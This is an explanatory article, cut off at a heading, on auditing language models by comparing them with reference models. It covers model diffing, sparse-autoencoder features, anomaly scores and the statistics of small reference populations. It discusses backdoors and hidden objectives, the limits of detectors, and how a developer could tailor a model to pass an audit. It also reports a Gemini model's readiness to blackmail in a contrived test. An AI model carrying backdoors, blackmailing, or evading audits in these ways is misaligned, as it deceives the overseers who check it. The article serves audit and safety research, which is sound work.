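# Auditing an AI model by comparing it with a population of similar models

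## Why compare a model with other models to audit it

Auditing an AI model means searching for behavior that its developer did not intend or did not disclose. The audited models are mostly large language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In most audits, the auditor writes prompts, collects the model's answers and scores them. The auditor can also compare the model under audit, the *target model*, with one or more *reference models*, whose behavior or inner workings represent what is normal, and examine where the target differs. Several reference models together form a *reference population*. This comparison may show which parts of the target deserve a closer look, even if the auditor cannot explain how the target works.

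### What tests leave out

Standard evaluations measure only the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind, so an unexpected shift between two versions of a model can go unmeasured, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Developers usually compress a model before release by storing its numbers at lower precision. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) compressed several openly downloadable models and ran the usual safety checks. The models passed, refusing harmful requests and picking the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. But when asked open questions, the same models produced unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers, in all eight languages tested. Ferrara is less sure that compression made the bias worse, and if it did not, a comparison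 with the uncompressed original would have missed the problem too. The case does show that the checks missed harm in longer exchanges because they sampled short ones.

Auditors could avoid this problem if they could fully read the network itself instead of its answers, but nobody can do that yet. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed for a full account of the mechanisms inside a neural network. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more pragmatic problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains.

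In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main function, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain obscure. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi called this an important update but not a sign that interpretability is about to be solved. That seems right, because listing what each neuron responds to is still some way from explaining how neurons combine to produce a given decision.

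Auditors also cannot rely only on reading what a model writes. Lindsey's team worries that as models grow more capable, they do more of their reasoning internally, which makes problems harder to catch from outputs and written reasoning alone.

### The "diff"

When someone updates a large program, a reviewer can use a utility called *diff* to list the changed lines and read only those. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of reading 50 changed lines instead of all one million. *Model diffing* applies this idea to neural networks by comparing two models' internals or output probabilities to find how they differ. The auditor can start from these differences, without having to name the danger beforehand.

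Comparing models is only partly like comparing versions of a program. Two versions of a program share most of their lines exactly, but further training can slightly change many of a network's weights at once, and if two networks started from different random weights, their weights don't correspond to each other. A tool therefore needs some unit that can be the same in both models before it can list their differences.

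### Training, features and things that hide

A language model's behavior comes from its *weights*, billions of numbers adjusted during training. According to *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, large companies usually pre-train a model for months on text scraped from the internet, then train it on higher-quality specialist data, and then use post-training to turn this general text predictor into an assistant with a personality and the ability to use tools. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at any moment. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model, called the *base model*, further on new data, usually far less than the original training used.

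When the network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but found that many seemed to respond to several. Researchers came to think that combinations of neurons represent concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". On this view, the meaningful unit is a *feature*, a direction in the activations that stands for a pattern or concept.

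A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover such directions. It learns a dictionary with more entries than the activations have numbers, and rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training pushes the sum to match $x$ while keeping nearly all the $f_i(x)$ at zero. The dictionaries are large. The one in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) had 131,072 features, of which about 200 were active at a time. It was learned by a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for two or more models.

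Someone still has to guess what each feature means and label it, generally by reading the texts on which it is most active. Astral Codex Ten mentions features that researchers took to mean "God" but that turned out to respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no evident connection. Researchers can check a label by *steering*, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model is writing, and seeing how the output changes. If suppressing a supposed censorship feature makes the answers consistently less censored, that is evidence that the feature causes the censorship rather than merely accompanying it.

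Two kinds of concealed behavior recur in audits. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare codeword, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. A *hidden objective* is a goal that the model does not disclose and that shapes its behavior across many situations. Backdoors are a practical worry for anyone who downloads modified models. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and users can't easily tell whether the uploader changed anything else. To learn whether auditors could find hidden behavior like this, researchers build *model organisms*, which are models they deliberately train to have a *planted behavior*.

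Much unwelcome behavior in AI models is unintended. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing it with the previous version might have revealed the change before release, but nobody ran that comparison, so this remains hypothetical.

### Four kinds of reference

The differences a comparison can reveal depend on how the reference model is related to the target. The closest reference is an earlier version of the target, either its base model or an earlier checkpoint. Any difference between the two comes from later training. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses only the models' outputs. It runs a fine-tuned model and its base on the same texts, measures how the score of each possible next token has changed, and pools the results into a ranked list of the tokens most characteristic of the fine-tuned model. Shone and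 Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare the two models neuron by neuron to look for backdoors and other planted behaviors. Developers can also compare checkpoints during training. The safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used model diffing to follow how behavior reflecting an awareness of being tested emerged from one checkpoint to the next. Comparing a model with its base misses whatever the base already contained, such as something harmful learned from pre-training data, because both models have it.

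A second possible reference is a copy of the target, trained by the same recipe on the same data but with a different *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The copy and the target differ only by chance, so comparing them shows how much difference chance produces, which researchers call the *noise floor*. The comparison can also expose a quirk that one run picked up by accident, but not anything that the data or the recipe reliably instils, since the copy will have learned that too. Copies are also expensive. Pre-training a large commercial model takes months, and an outside auditor can hardly ask the developer to repeat it. Copying small models, or repeating only the fine-tuning stage, is more realistic.

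Siblings, meaning other models from the same developer, are easier to come by. Comparing them can reveal what is peculiar to one release, such as a change in post-training that affected only the newest model. However, outsiders often can't tell how independent siblings are. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* notes that companies often train smaller members of a family on the outputs of a larger one. It also estimates, from quizzes about dated events, that all of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards come from a single pre-training run. If this is correct, comparing two of those models would not reveal what both learned from that run.

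A model can also pick up traits from the examples it learns from. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had behaviors missing from other models, including confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in one highly contrived test. They traced both largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the fine-tuning examples. A sibling model that learned from the same teacher would probably share these behaviors, so it would be a poor reference for finding them.

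Engels and Nanda instead compared Gemini's post-training with that of Olmo, a model from another developer. This is the most distant of the four references and the only one that can reveal what all of a developer's models have in common, including the effects of its pre-training data and company policies. Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared models across developers, pairing Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen, and an OpenAI model with one from DeepSeek. Models this distant differ in many ways, and Anthropic warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to a meaningful risk. The comparison also can't show whether a developer chose a difference or it came from the data unintentionally.

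Most published model diffing uses a single reference, usually the base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken made this observation in February 2026, adding that earlier work had shown the practical value of crosscoders only for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Diff Mining* and the neuron study by Shone and Dunlap, both later, also compare these two. Even the comparisons across developers took two models at a time, so using a *population* of references is still more of a proposal than a practice. When two unrelated models differ, the comparison alone doesn't show which one is unusual. A base model avoids that ambiguity because it is known to have come first. With unrelated models, an auditor needs more references to tell whether the unusual model is the target or the reference.

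### Odd models and odd inputs

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* has a similar name but a different aim. It looks for individual inputs that a single model handles in an unusual way. It compares the model's activity on each input with the same model's activity on inputs that people trust, rather than with another model. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a system that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The system may predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will be there or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. A detector should flag outputs produced for what Erik, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, calls "unusual reasons", without a human having to understand those reasons.

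Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They fitted the detectors only to easy Alice questions, which served as trusted examples of normal behavior, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with unfamiliar names. A typical detector measured how far the activations were from the average of the trusted activations, adjusting for how widely those spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

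On arithmetic, the best detectors scored 0.976 or higher with both models. On the other five subjects, the detectors' average score for Llama ranged from 0.415 to 0.529, roughly chance. This was partly because Llama had not properly learned the Bob behavior on three of them, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also did badly on the other two, city populations and text sentiment, where Llama had learned the behavior. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

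EleutherAI, the research group that ran both versions of the experiment, had reported a much better average of 0.95 in the earlier one, where the prompts used only the names Alice and Bob. Using more names made the task harder, which fits the group's suspicion that the original detectors had been picking up the name rather than the way of reasoning. In *mad research update 2*, the group concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods do not reliably detect, and put the work aside.

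These results do not carry over directly to comparisons between models, which use different evidence. A backdoored model may differ from its base even on ordinary text, whereas an input detector has nothing to flag until the trigger appears. But the results do suggest that odd behavior need not leave an equally odd trace in the activations. In EleutherAI's tests, the detectors did well where the activations for Alice and Bob prompts were far apart, but Llama behaved differently on the two kinds of prompt without much separation between their activations.

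### The argument in five premises

Call a dictionary feature *shared* if it helps to reconstruct the activations of every model in a comparison, and *exclusive* if it serves only one of them. The case for auditing by comparison then rests on five premises:

1. Separately trained models learn largely the same features.
2. A harmful addition to the target is not among those common features.
3. The tools can tell shared features from exclusive ones.
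4. Real differences between models are larger than chance variation.
5. An auditor can read what the comparison flags, and check it.

If all five premises hold, the auditor can treat the shared features as normal and spend the available time on the rest. The time saved depends on convergence (premise 1), without which almost every feature of the target would look exclusive and the comparison would not narrow the search. Comparing the target with its base model depends less on this premise, because a fine-tuned model inherits its features from the base model instead of learning them from scratch. That may be one reason researchers have favored base models as the reference.

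If one of the premises is false, the auditor may either miss a harm or get false alarms, depending on the premise. The auditor misses a harm without knowing it if every model in the population learned the same bad habit from the same internet text, or if a tool mislabels an exclusive feature as shared. The auditor gets false alarms if chance variation is large or the models have less in common than expected. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider false alarms the less harmful mistake in a safety audit, which is reasonable as long as someone can get through them. With thousands of flags, people may not be able to, so the argument needs to include the ability to read and check them.

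The second premise also assumes that the dangerous change is an addition. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) objects that methods such as crosscoders assume that individual features can account for the difference between two models. As its title suggests, training may instead change when a model uses an ability it already had. A dangerous change of that sort might add no new feature for a dictionary to find. Comparing only the models' outputs avoids this problem and the need to match features. Kempf and colleagues studied one such method, in which a language model describes in plain words how two models' behavior differs. But it can describe only differences that appear in the answers it receives, so it will miss a backdoor whose trigger never comes up.

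Finally, this all assumes that the developer has not tailored the target to pass the audit. A developer who knows which references and tools the auditor will use could train the target to resemble those references on whatever the tools measure, while keeping the unwanted behavior.

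## What counts as anomalous relative to a reference population

Auditors who treat what models share as normal need a rule for how much a target model may differ from the references. No two training runs give identical models, so a difference alone is little evidence of an anomaly. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) proposed a definition and a score. They treat the behavior of a chosen set of reference models as normal and call a model anomalous if its behavior differs from that of the references, for example if it does better or worse on unusual test images. The same model can therefore be anomalous relative to one population and normal relative to another.

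The score compares distances. The auditor gives the same input to the target and to $n$ references and records, for each model, some description of how it processed the input. Denain and Steinhardt used pictures as descriptions, but activations or written answers would also do, provided there is a way to measure the distance $d$ between two of them. If $z$ is the target's description and $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are those of the references, the anomaly score is

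$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

The score is the target's mean distance to the references divided by the mean distance among the references. A score near 1 means the target is about as far from the references as they are from one another.

Suppose the distances between three references are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, with a mean of 0.32. The target's distances from the three references are 0.40, 0.44 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.40. Its score is 0.40/0.32 = 1.25, so on average it is 25 percent further from the references than they are from each other. With only one reference, such as a base model, the score is undefined because there are no distances between references to divide by.

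### Scoring the references in the same way

Whether 1.25 is high depends on the scores that normal models get. Denain and Steinhardt average each model's score over many inputs and count the target as detected if it outscores every reference. Their definition leaves open whether a reference's distance to itself, which is zero, goes into its own average. In the example, the choice changes the references' scores a good deal:

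| Model | Score with itself included | Score with itself left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Reference 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Reference 3 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Target | 1.25 | 1.25 |

To score reference 1 with itself left out, the auditor divides its mean distance to the other two references (0.31) by the distance between those two (0.34). If the auditor instead includes each reference's zero distance to itself, the references' average score falls to $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.67 with three references and 0.92 with twelve. Clean targets have no zero in their means, so they would still average about 1. If the scores of clean models varied by only a few percent, nearly every clean target would score higher than all twelve references and look anomalous.

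Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, examine this problem for ordinary data points. They prefer methods that judge the new case and the left-out case by the same standard. Even then the error rates are approximations, because each reference helps both to define what is normal and to set the threshold. The anomaly score can be made symmetric with almost no extra computation by pooling the target with the references and scoring each model against all the others. In the example, the target's mean distance to the others is then 0.40, and those of the references are 0.34, 0.36 and 0.34, so the target still has the highest score.

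### Five visualization methods against 24 odd models

Denain and Steinhardt trained 12 reference models on the ImageNet photo collection. All were ResNet-50s, a standard image classifier, trained with the same settings but different random seeds. They compared these with 24 anomalous ResNet-50s. Ten had what they call stark anomalies, most of which clearly lower accuracy on ordinary photos. Of these ten, three were trained on noisy images, six were trained to withstand tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, and one was trained on restyled images that made it rely on shape more than texture. The other 14 had subtle anomalies. Six contained backdoors, four were trained on images with the number of the correct class printed in a corner (a spurious cue), three were trained without any images of one class, and one was trained on photos with blurred faces.

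The descriptions came from five visualization methods. Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM highlight the parts of an image that most affected the classification. Caricatures synthesizes a new image that excites a chosen layer in the same direction as the original did. Each method was run on 50 random ImageNet photos, and distances between the resulting images came from a metric that tracks human judgments of similarity. The table shows how many models of each kind scored higher than all 12 references.

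| Method | Stark (10) | Backdoor (6) | Spurious cue (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the five methods made 47 of 50 possible detections for the stark anomalies and 26 of 70 for the subtle ones. Most of the successes were on models that a plain accuracy test would also have flagged. The models trained on noisy images classified at most 40 percent of ordinary photos correctly, and the one trained on restyled images about 60 percent. No method detected a model trained without images of backpacks, which got every backpack wrong but was otherwise normal. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that different classes share most of their features, so removing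 one class changes little of what the network learns.

The choice of distance also mattered. The general pattern held with two other versions of the similarity metric, but Guided Backpropagation detected one backdoored model with the first and five with the second, instead of four.

The study is dated, since it tested image classifiers with the visualization tools of its time and today's audits mostly concern language models. Its failures are still informative because, as the paper notes, the tests were easy. References that differ only in seed lie close together, so even a small deviation should stand out, and half of the backdoors involved altering 30 to 50 percent of the training images. References from several developers would lie further apart, so an auditor using them would probably miss more.

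### Detecting a model and locating its odd inputs

Detecting that a model is anomalous does not show which inputs make it misbehave. In a separate test, Denain and Steinhardt examined whether anomaly scores could identify such inputs for the 14 subtle anomalies. For each model, they took 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the model behaved oddly, such as images containing a backdoor's trigger, and checked whether the second group got higher anomaly scores. They measured success by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the results, 54 percent lay between 0.4 and 0.6, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few images, and only 31 percent exceeded 0.7.

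A method could be good at one task and bad at the other. Integrated Gradients detected only one of the six backdoored models, yet it picked out the trigger images with an AUROC of at least 0.94 for all six. Caricatures detected all six models, but at most layers it did little better than chance at picking out the trigger images. This is probably because the detection test used ordinary photos without triggers, on which a backdoored model's highlighted regions could look normal even though its layers had changed. So a low score may only mean that the auditor lacked the right inputs. Picking out the trigger images was also easier in this test than in a real audit, where the auditor isn't given a set of inputs that includes the anomalous ones.

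### What a population of a given size permits

Ranking the models by score gives the auditor an error rate. Suppose the target is *exchangeable* with the references, meaning that it is just one more product of the process that made them, so that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. Then the target has the highest score by luck alone with probability $1/(n+1)$. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the general formula, where $S$ is the target's score and $S_i$ that of reference $i$:

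$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \geq S\}}{n+1}$$

This *conformal p-value* measures how often a normal model would rank so high. It requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. With $n$ references, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, however strange the target is. This minimum is 1/2 with one reference and 1/13, or about 0.077, with twelve. Reaching the customary threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 references, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

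Denain and Steinhardt's rule would therefore flag about one clean model in 13, provided the references are scored the same way as the target. An auditor who ran all five methods and acted on any alarm could flag up to 5 in 13. An auditor can get an exact guarantee by using some references to define normal and ranking the target only among the rest, but this makes the p-values coarser. Splitting 12 references into two groups of six raises the smallest possible p-value from 1/13 to 1/7.

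Even an exact guarantee holds only on average over the reference populations an auditor might draw. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that someone who draws an unlucky set and keeps reusing it can get systematically invalid results. Suppose an auditor fixes a score in advance, draws 12 independent reference models, and flags any model that scores higher than all 12. There is a 28 percent chance ($0.9^{12}$) that none of the 12 falls in the highest-scoring tenth of normal models, in which case the rule wrongly flags more than 10 percent of normal models.

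Exchangeability can fail for innocent reasons. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for backdoors in small language models by measuring how much fine-tuning had changed a model's response to each token in its vocabulary. The raw measurements were nearly useless because they correlated at 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model. Khilar therefore measured how many standard deviations each token's change was above that token's average in a handful of clean fine-tunes, and flagged a model if its largest value exceeded the largest among held-out clean models.

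The rule flagged the backdoored models, but also two of six clean ones. Khilar had trained those two at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that run. For the base model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold came from a single clean model, so by rank alone a clean target had an even chance of exceeding it.

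### Thousands of features at once

Most comparisons of internals produce a score for each of many features, so some normal features will look anomalous by chance. If an auditor tests 10,000 features at the 0.01 level and all of them are normal, about 100 will still be flagged. With only 12 references, the auditor can't reach even that level, because a normal target has a 1 in 13 chance of exceeding all 12 on any given feature. Flagging every feature on which it does so would give about 770 false flags.

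The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false flag at or below 0.05 across 10,000 features, the auditor would test each feature at 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. A rank-based p-value can get that low only with at least 199,999 reference models.

Auditors need fewer reference values if they tolerate some false flags. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that are false, and auditors can limit it with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, calculated how many reference values the procedure needs to do about as well as it would if the normal distribution were known. For $m$ tests, a permitted rate of $\alpha$ and $k$ detectable real differences, the number is roughly $m/(\alpha k)$. With 10,000 features, a rate of 5 percent and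 100 detectable differences, this is 2,000. If half of the features have detectable differences, 40 are enough, but if only one does, the number goes back up to 200,000. An audit for one hidden behavior may be close to this last case.

Brain-imaging researchers, who test thousands of points in a scan at once, often instead base the threshold on the distribution of the scan's largest value under normal conditions. This works because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a false flag occurs somewhere in the scan only if the largest value exceeds the threshold. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how to build that distribution by shuffling the data repeatedly and recording the maximum over the whole image each time.

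An auditor can do the same with models by recording each model's most extreme feature score and ranking the target's maximum among those of the references. Nineteen references are then enough for a significance level of 0.05, however many features there are, and any target feature that scores above all 19 maxima counts as anomalous individually. Khilar's use of the largest value is a version of this method. The method is less sensitive, because a small change in one feature has to exceed the most extreme feature score of every reference. The auditor needs to put features on a common scale first, or the noisiest ones will set the threshold.

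### Rules that assume a distribution

Many detectors get around the limits of ranking by assuming a shape for the distribution of normal scores. *TERD* (Mo, Huang et al., 2024) looks for backdoors in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It reconstructs a possible trigger from the model and computes two numbers for how far the trigger departs from ordinary noise. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each number from 100 clean models, then flags any model more than three standard deviations above the mean on either one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, this rule made no mistakes with 100 clean and 120 backdoored models.

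If the scores follow a normal distribution, only 0.135 percent of clean models will score more than three standard deviations above the mean on a given number. Supporting a rate that low by ranking would require 740 reference models. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most 10 percent. Flagging none of 100 clean models also leaves some doubt, since a rule that wrongly flags 3 percent of clean models would produce the same result about one time in 20.

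The rule also treats the mean and standard deviation as known, which is reasonable with 100 references but not with a few. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when comparing one patient with a small control group. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of one person, notes that with fewer than 50 controls, counting standard deviations exaggerates how abnormal the individual is. A modified t-test corrects this by accounting for the uncertainty in the estimated mean and standard deviation. For a target three standard deviations above the mean, it gives a p-value of about 0.0075 with 12 references and 0.06 with three, compared with 0.00135 from the normal distribution.

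In the earlier example, the p-value depends heavily on these assumptions. The references scored 0.91, 1.00 and 1.10, so the target's 1.25 is 2.6 standard deviations above their mean. Treating the mean and standard deviation as known gives a p-value of 0.0045, the modified t-test gives 0.076, and the rank gives 0.25. All three use the same data, so an auditor who reports only the first is relying mostly on the assumption that the mean and standard deviation are known.

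A p-value threshold is sometimes just a tuned cutoff. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries in an AI contest, describes a backdoor detector that compares the classes within one image classifier. The detector fits an exponential distribution to the model's highest confidence for each class, leaving out the largest value, and flags the model if the omitted value's p-value is below 0.08. Because the detector tests only the largest value, that p-value will often be low by chance. If ten confidences followed the fitted distribution, the largest would have a p-value below 0.08 more than half of the time. The detector's false-alarm rate is therefore not 8 percent, though the cutoff may still separate the contest's models well.

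### Counting models, not prompts

Writing more prompts does not enlarge the reference population. Treating the extra prompts as if they did would repeat a long-standing mistake in biology called *pseudoreplication*. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having more data points than genuine replicates and analyzing them all as if they were independent. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed animal experiments that treated the parents and measured the offspring. Only 22 percent had replicated the correct unit, and nearly half had committed pseudoreplication.

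In an audit against a population, the genuine replicate is the model. If normal models differ from one another with variance $\sigma_M^2$, and a model's results vary from prompt to prompt with variance $\sigma_P^2$, then a model's average over $m$ independent prompts has variance

$$\sigma_M^2 + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m}$$

More prompts shrink the second term but do not change the first. They still help, because they make the measurement of each model more precise and may reveal behavior that fewer prompts would miss. But the ResNet experiment, which used 50 photos, still had a sample of 12 reference models, not 600. Similarly, five references yield ten pairwise distances but are still only five models. Pooling the scores of 10,000 features from 12 references into 120,000 "normal" values is also misleading, because features within one model vary together and some vary much more than others.

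Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MultiBERTs* that results from one trained model may not apply to the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, with different random seeds. They recommend a statistical method that resamples seeds and test examples separately. Each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialized chips. With all 25 as the reference population, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/26, or about 0.038.

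References are much cheaper in mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for anomalous inputs rather than anomalous models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, uses a trusted set of clean inputs, and an auditor can collect thousands of those for less than it costs to train one more model.

### Anomalous does not mean harmful, intended or new

Several of the anomalous models in the ResNet experiment were arguably improvements. Six had learned to withstand attempts to fool them, and training on blurred faces can protect the privacy of the people in the photos. A high score shows that a model is unusual, but someone still has to work out whether the difference does any harm. A flawed model can also score low if the reference models share its flaw.

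An anomaly can also be unintended. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT and compared them with the original, which did better than all 25 at recognizing duplicate questions and worse than the copies on a reading-comprehension test. The researchers suggest that both chance and small differences in training may be responsible. Chance would explain part of the result, because they compared the models on ten tests, and a normal model would come first or last among the 26 on an average of 0.8 of them.

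If the references come from other developers, the target may stand out for a trait that is not new, such as one it inherited from its base model or one its developer's models have had for years. Denain and Steinhardt also note that a large new model will often look anomalous beside older ones in ways that do not matter to an auditor looking for particular problems. They suggest that it may be better to measure how far a model departs from a specification of what it should do, which would not require any normal models.

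## Whether independently trained models learn the same features

Reference models from other developers save an auditor work only if separately trained models share most of their features. Three hypotheses make different claims that bear on this.

### Universality, Platonic representations and natural abstractions

In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," which they called *universality*. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. If the claim is right, a feature of the target should have counterparts in models with a different architecture, training data or developer. The claim does not specify how many of the target's features have counterparts.

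In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that the representations of different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as images and text. A model's *representation* is the list of activations it computes for each input, and the convergence is in particular in which inputs end up close together. Architecture and developer should matter less as models grow and learn more tasks, because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. Huh and colleagues make exceptions for models whose data contain different information and for specialized systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures.

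They also give a proof for an idealized case. A *contrastive* learner practices telling pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, and under mild assumptions about the world, its representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

The similarity of two observations is then, up to a constant $c$, the log of how much more likely one becomes given the other. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images and for captions, so learners trained on either learn the same similarities. Language models don't learn this way, so the proof is only suggestive for them. But it implies that models will differ wherever their training data pair things differently. This would help an auditor, since training a model to respond to a codeword with sabotage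 creates a pairing that the reference models never learned.

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* attributes shared concepts to the structure of the world rather than the structure of networks. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself. For example, someone across the street needs to know that a car is coming, but not where each of its bolts is. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same high-level summaries, which are also the concepts people use. If so, differences in data, architecture and developer should matter little for high-level concepts, as long as the models learn about the same world. The hypothesis doesn't predict this for low-level details or arbitrary associations, such as a backdoor's codeword.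 It is far from established, and *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's agenda, criticizes both the agenda's progress and its relevance to alignment.

Premise 1 is closest to universality but is stronger, because it requires *most* features to have counterparts. Most of the measurements concern the Platonic hypothesis.

### Ways of measuring convergence

The simplest measure is *nearest-neighbor overlap*. Researchers give two models the same $n$ inputs. For each input, they list the $k$ other inputs that each model places closest to it and compute the fraction that the two lists share. If the three nearest neighbors of a bread recipe are texts about cake, pizza and flour in one model, and about cake, flour and beer in the other, the overlap is 2/3. The score is the average over all inputs, and unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ by chance.

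*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) also takes into account how similar the inputs are. For each model, it uses a table of the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs, after centering, and compares the two tables, $G$ and $H$:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij} H_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator scales the score so that identical tables get 1. Rotating one model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the score unchanged.

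*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers join the first $k$ layers of model $f$ to the upper layers of model $g$ through a learned linear map:

$$F(x) = g_{>k}\big(W f_{\le k}(x) + b\big)$$

Only $W$ and $b$ are trained. If the stitched model works well, the two networks have compatible representations at that depth. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used such maps to move sparse autoencoders from small language models to larger ones. Starting from the transferred autoencoder could halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model.

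Shared dictionaries are the only one of these measures that works feature by feature. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version for any number of models. An encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ turns the activations $A^{(i)}$ of one model into a sparse code $Z$, and every model $j$ has its own decoder $D^{(j)}$ that must reconstruct its activations from that same code:

$$Z = \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)}), \qquad \hat A^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}$$

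Training a shared dictionary across models rewards agreement between them, so part of any agreement comes from the method. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that these dictionaries align only the numbering of the concepts, and each model still has its own version of every concept.

### The dispute over the Platonic hypothesis

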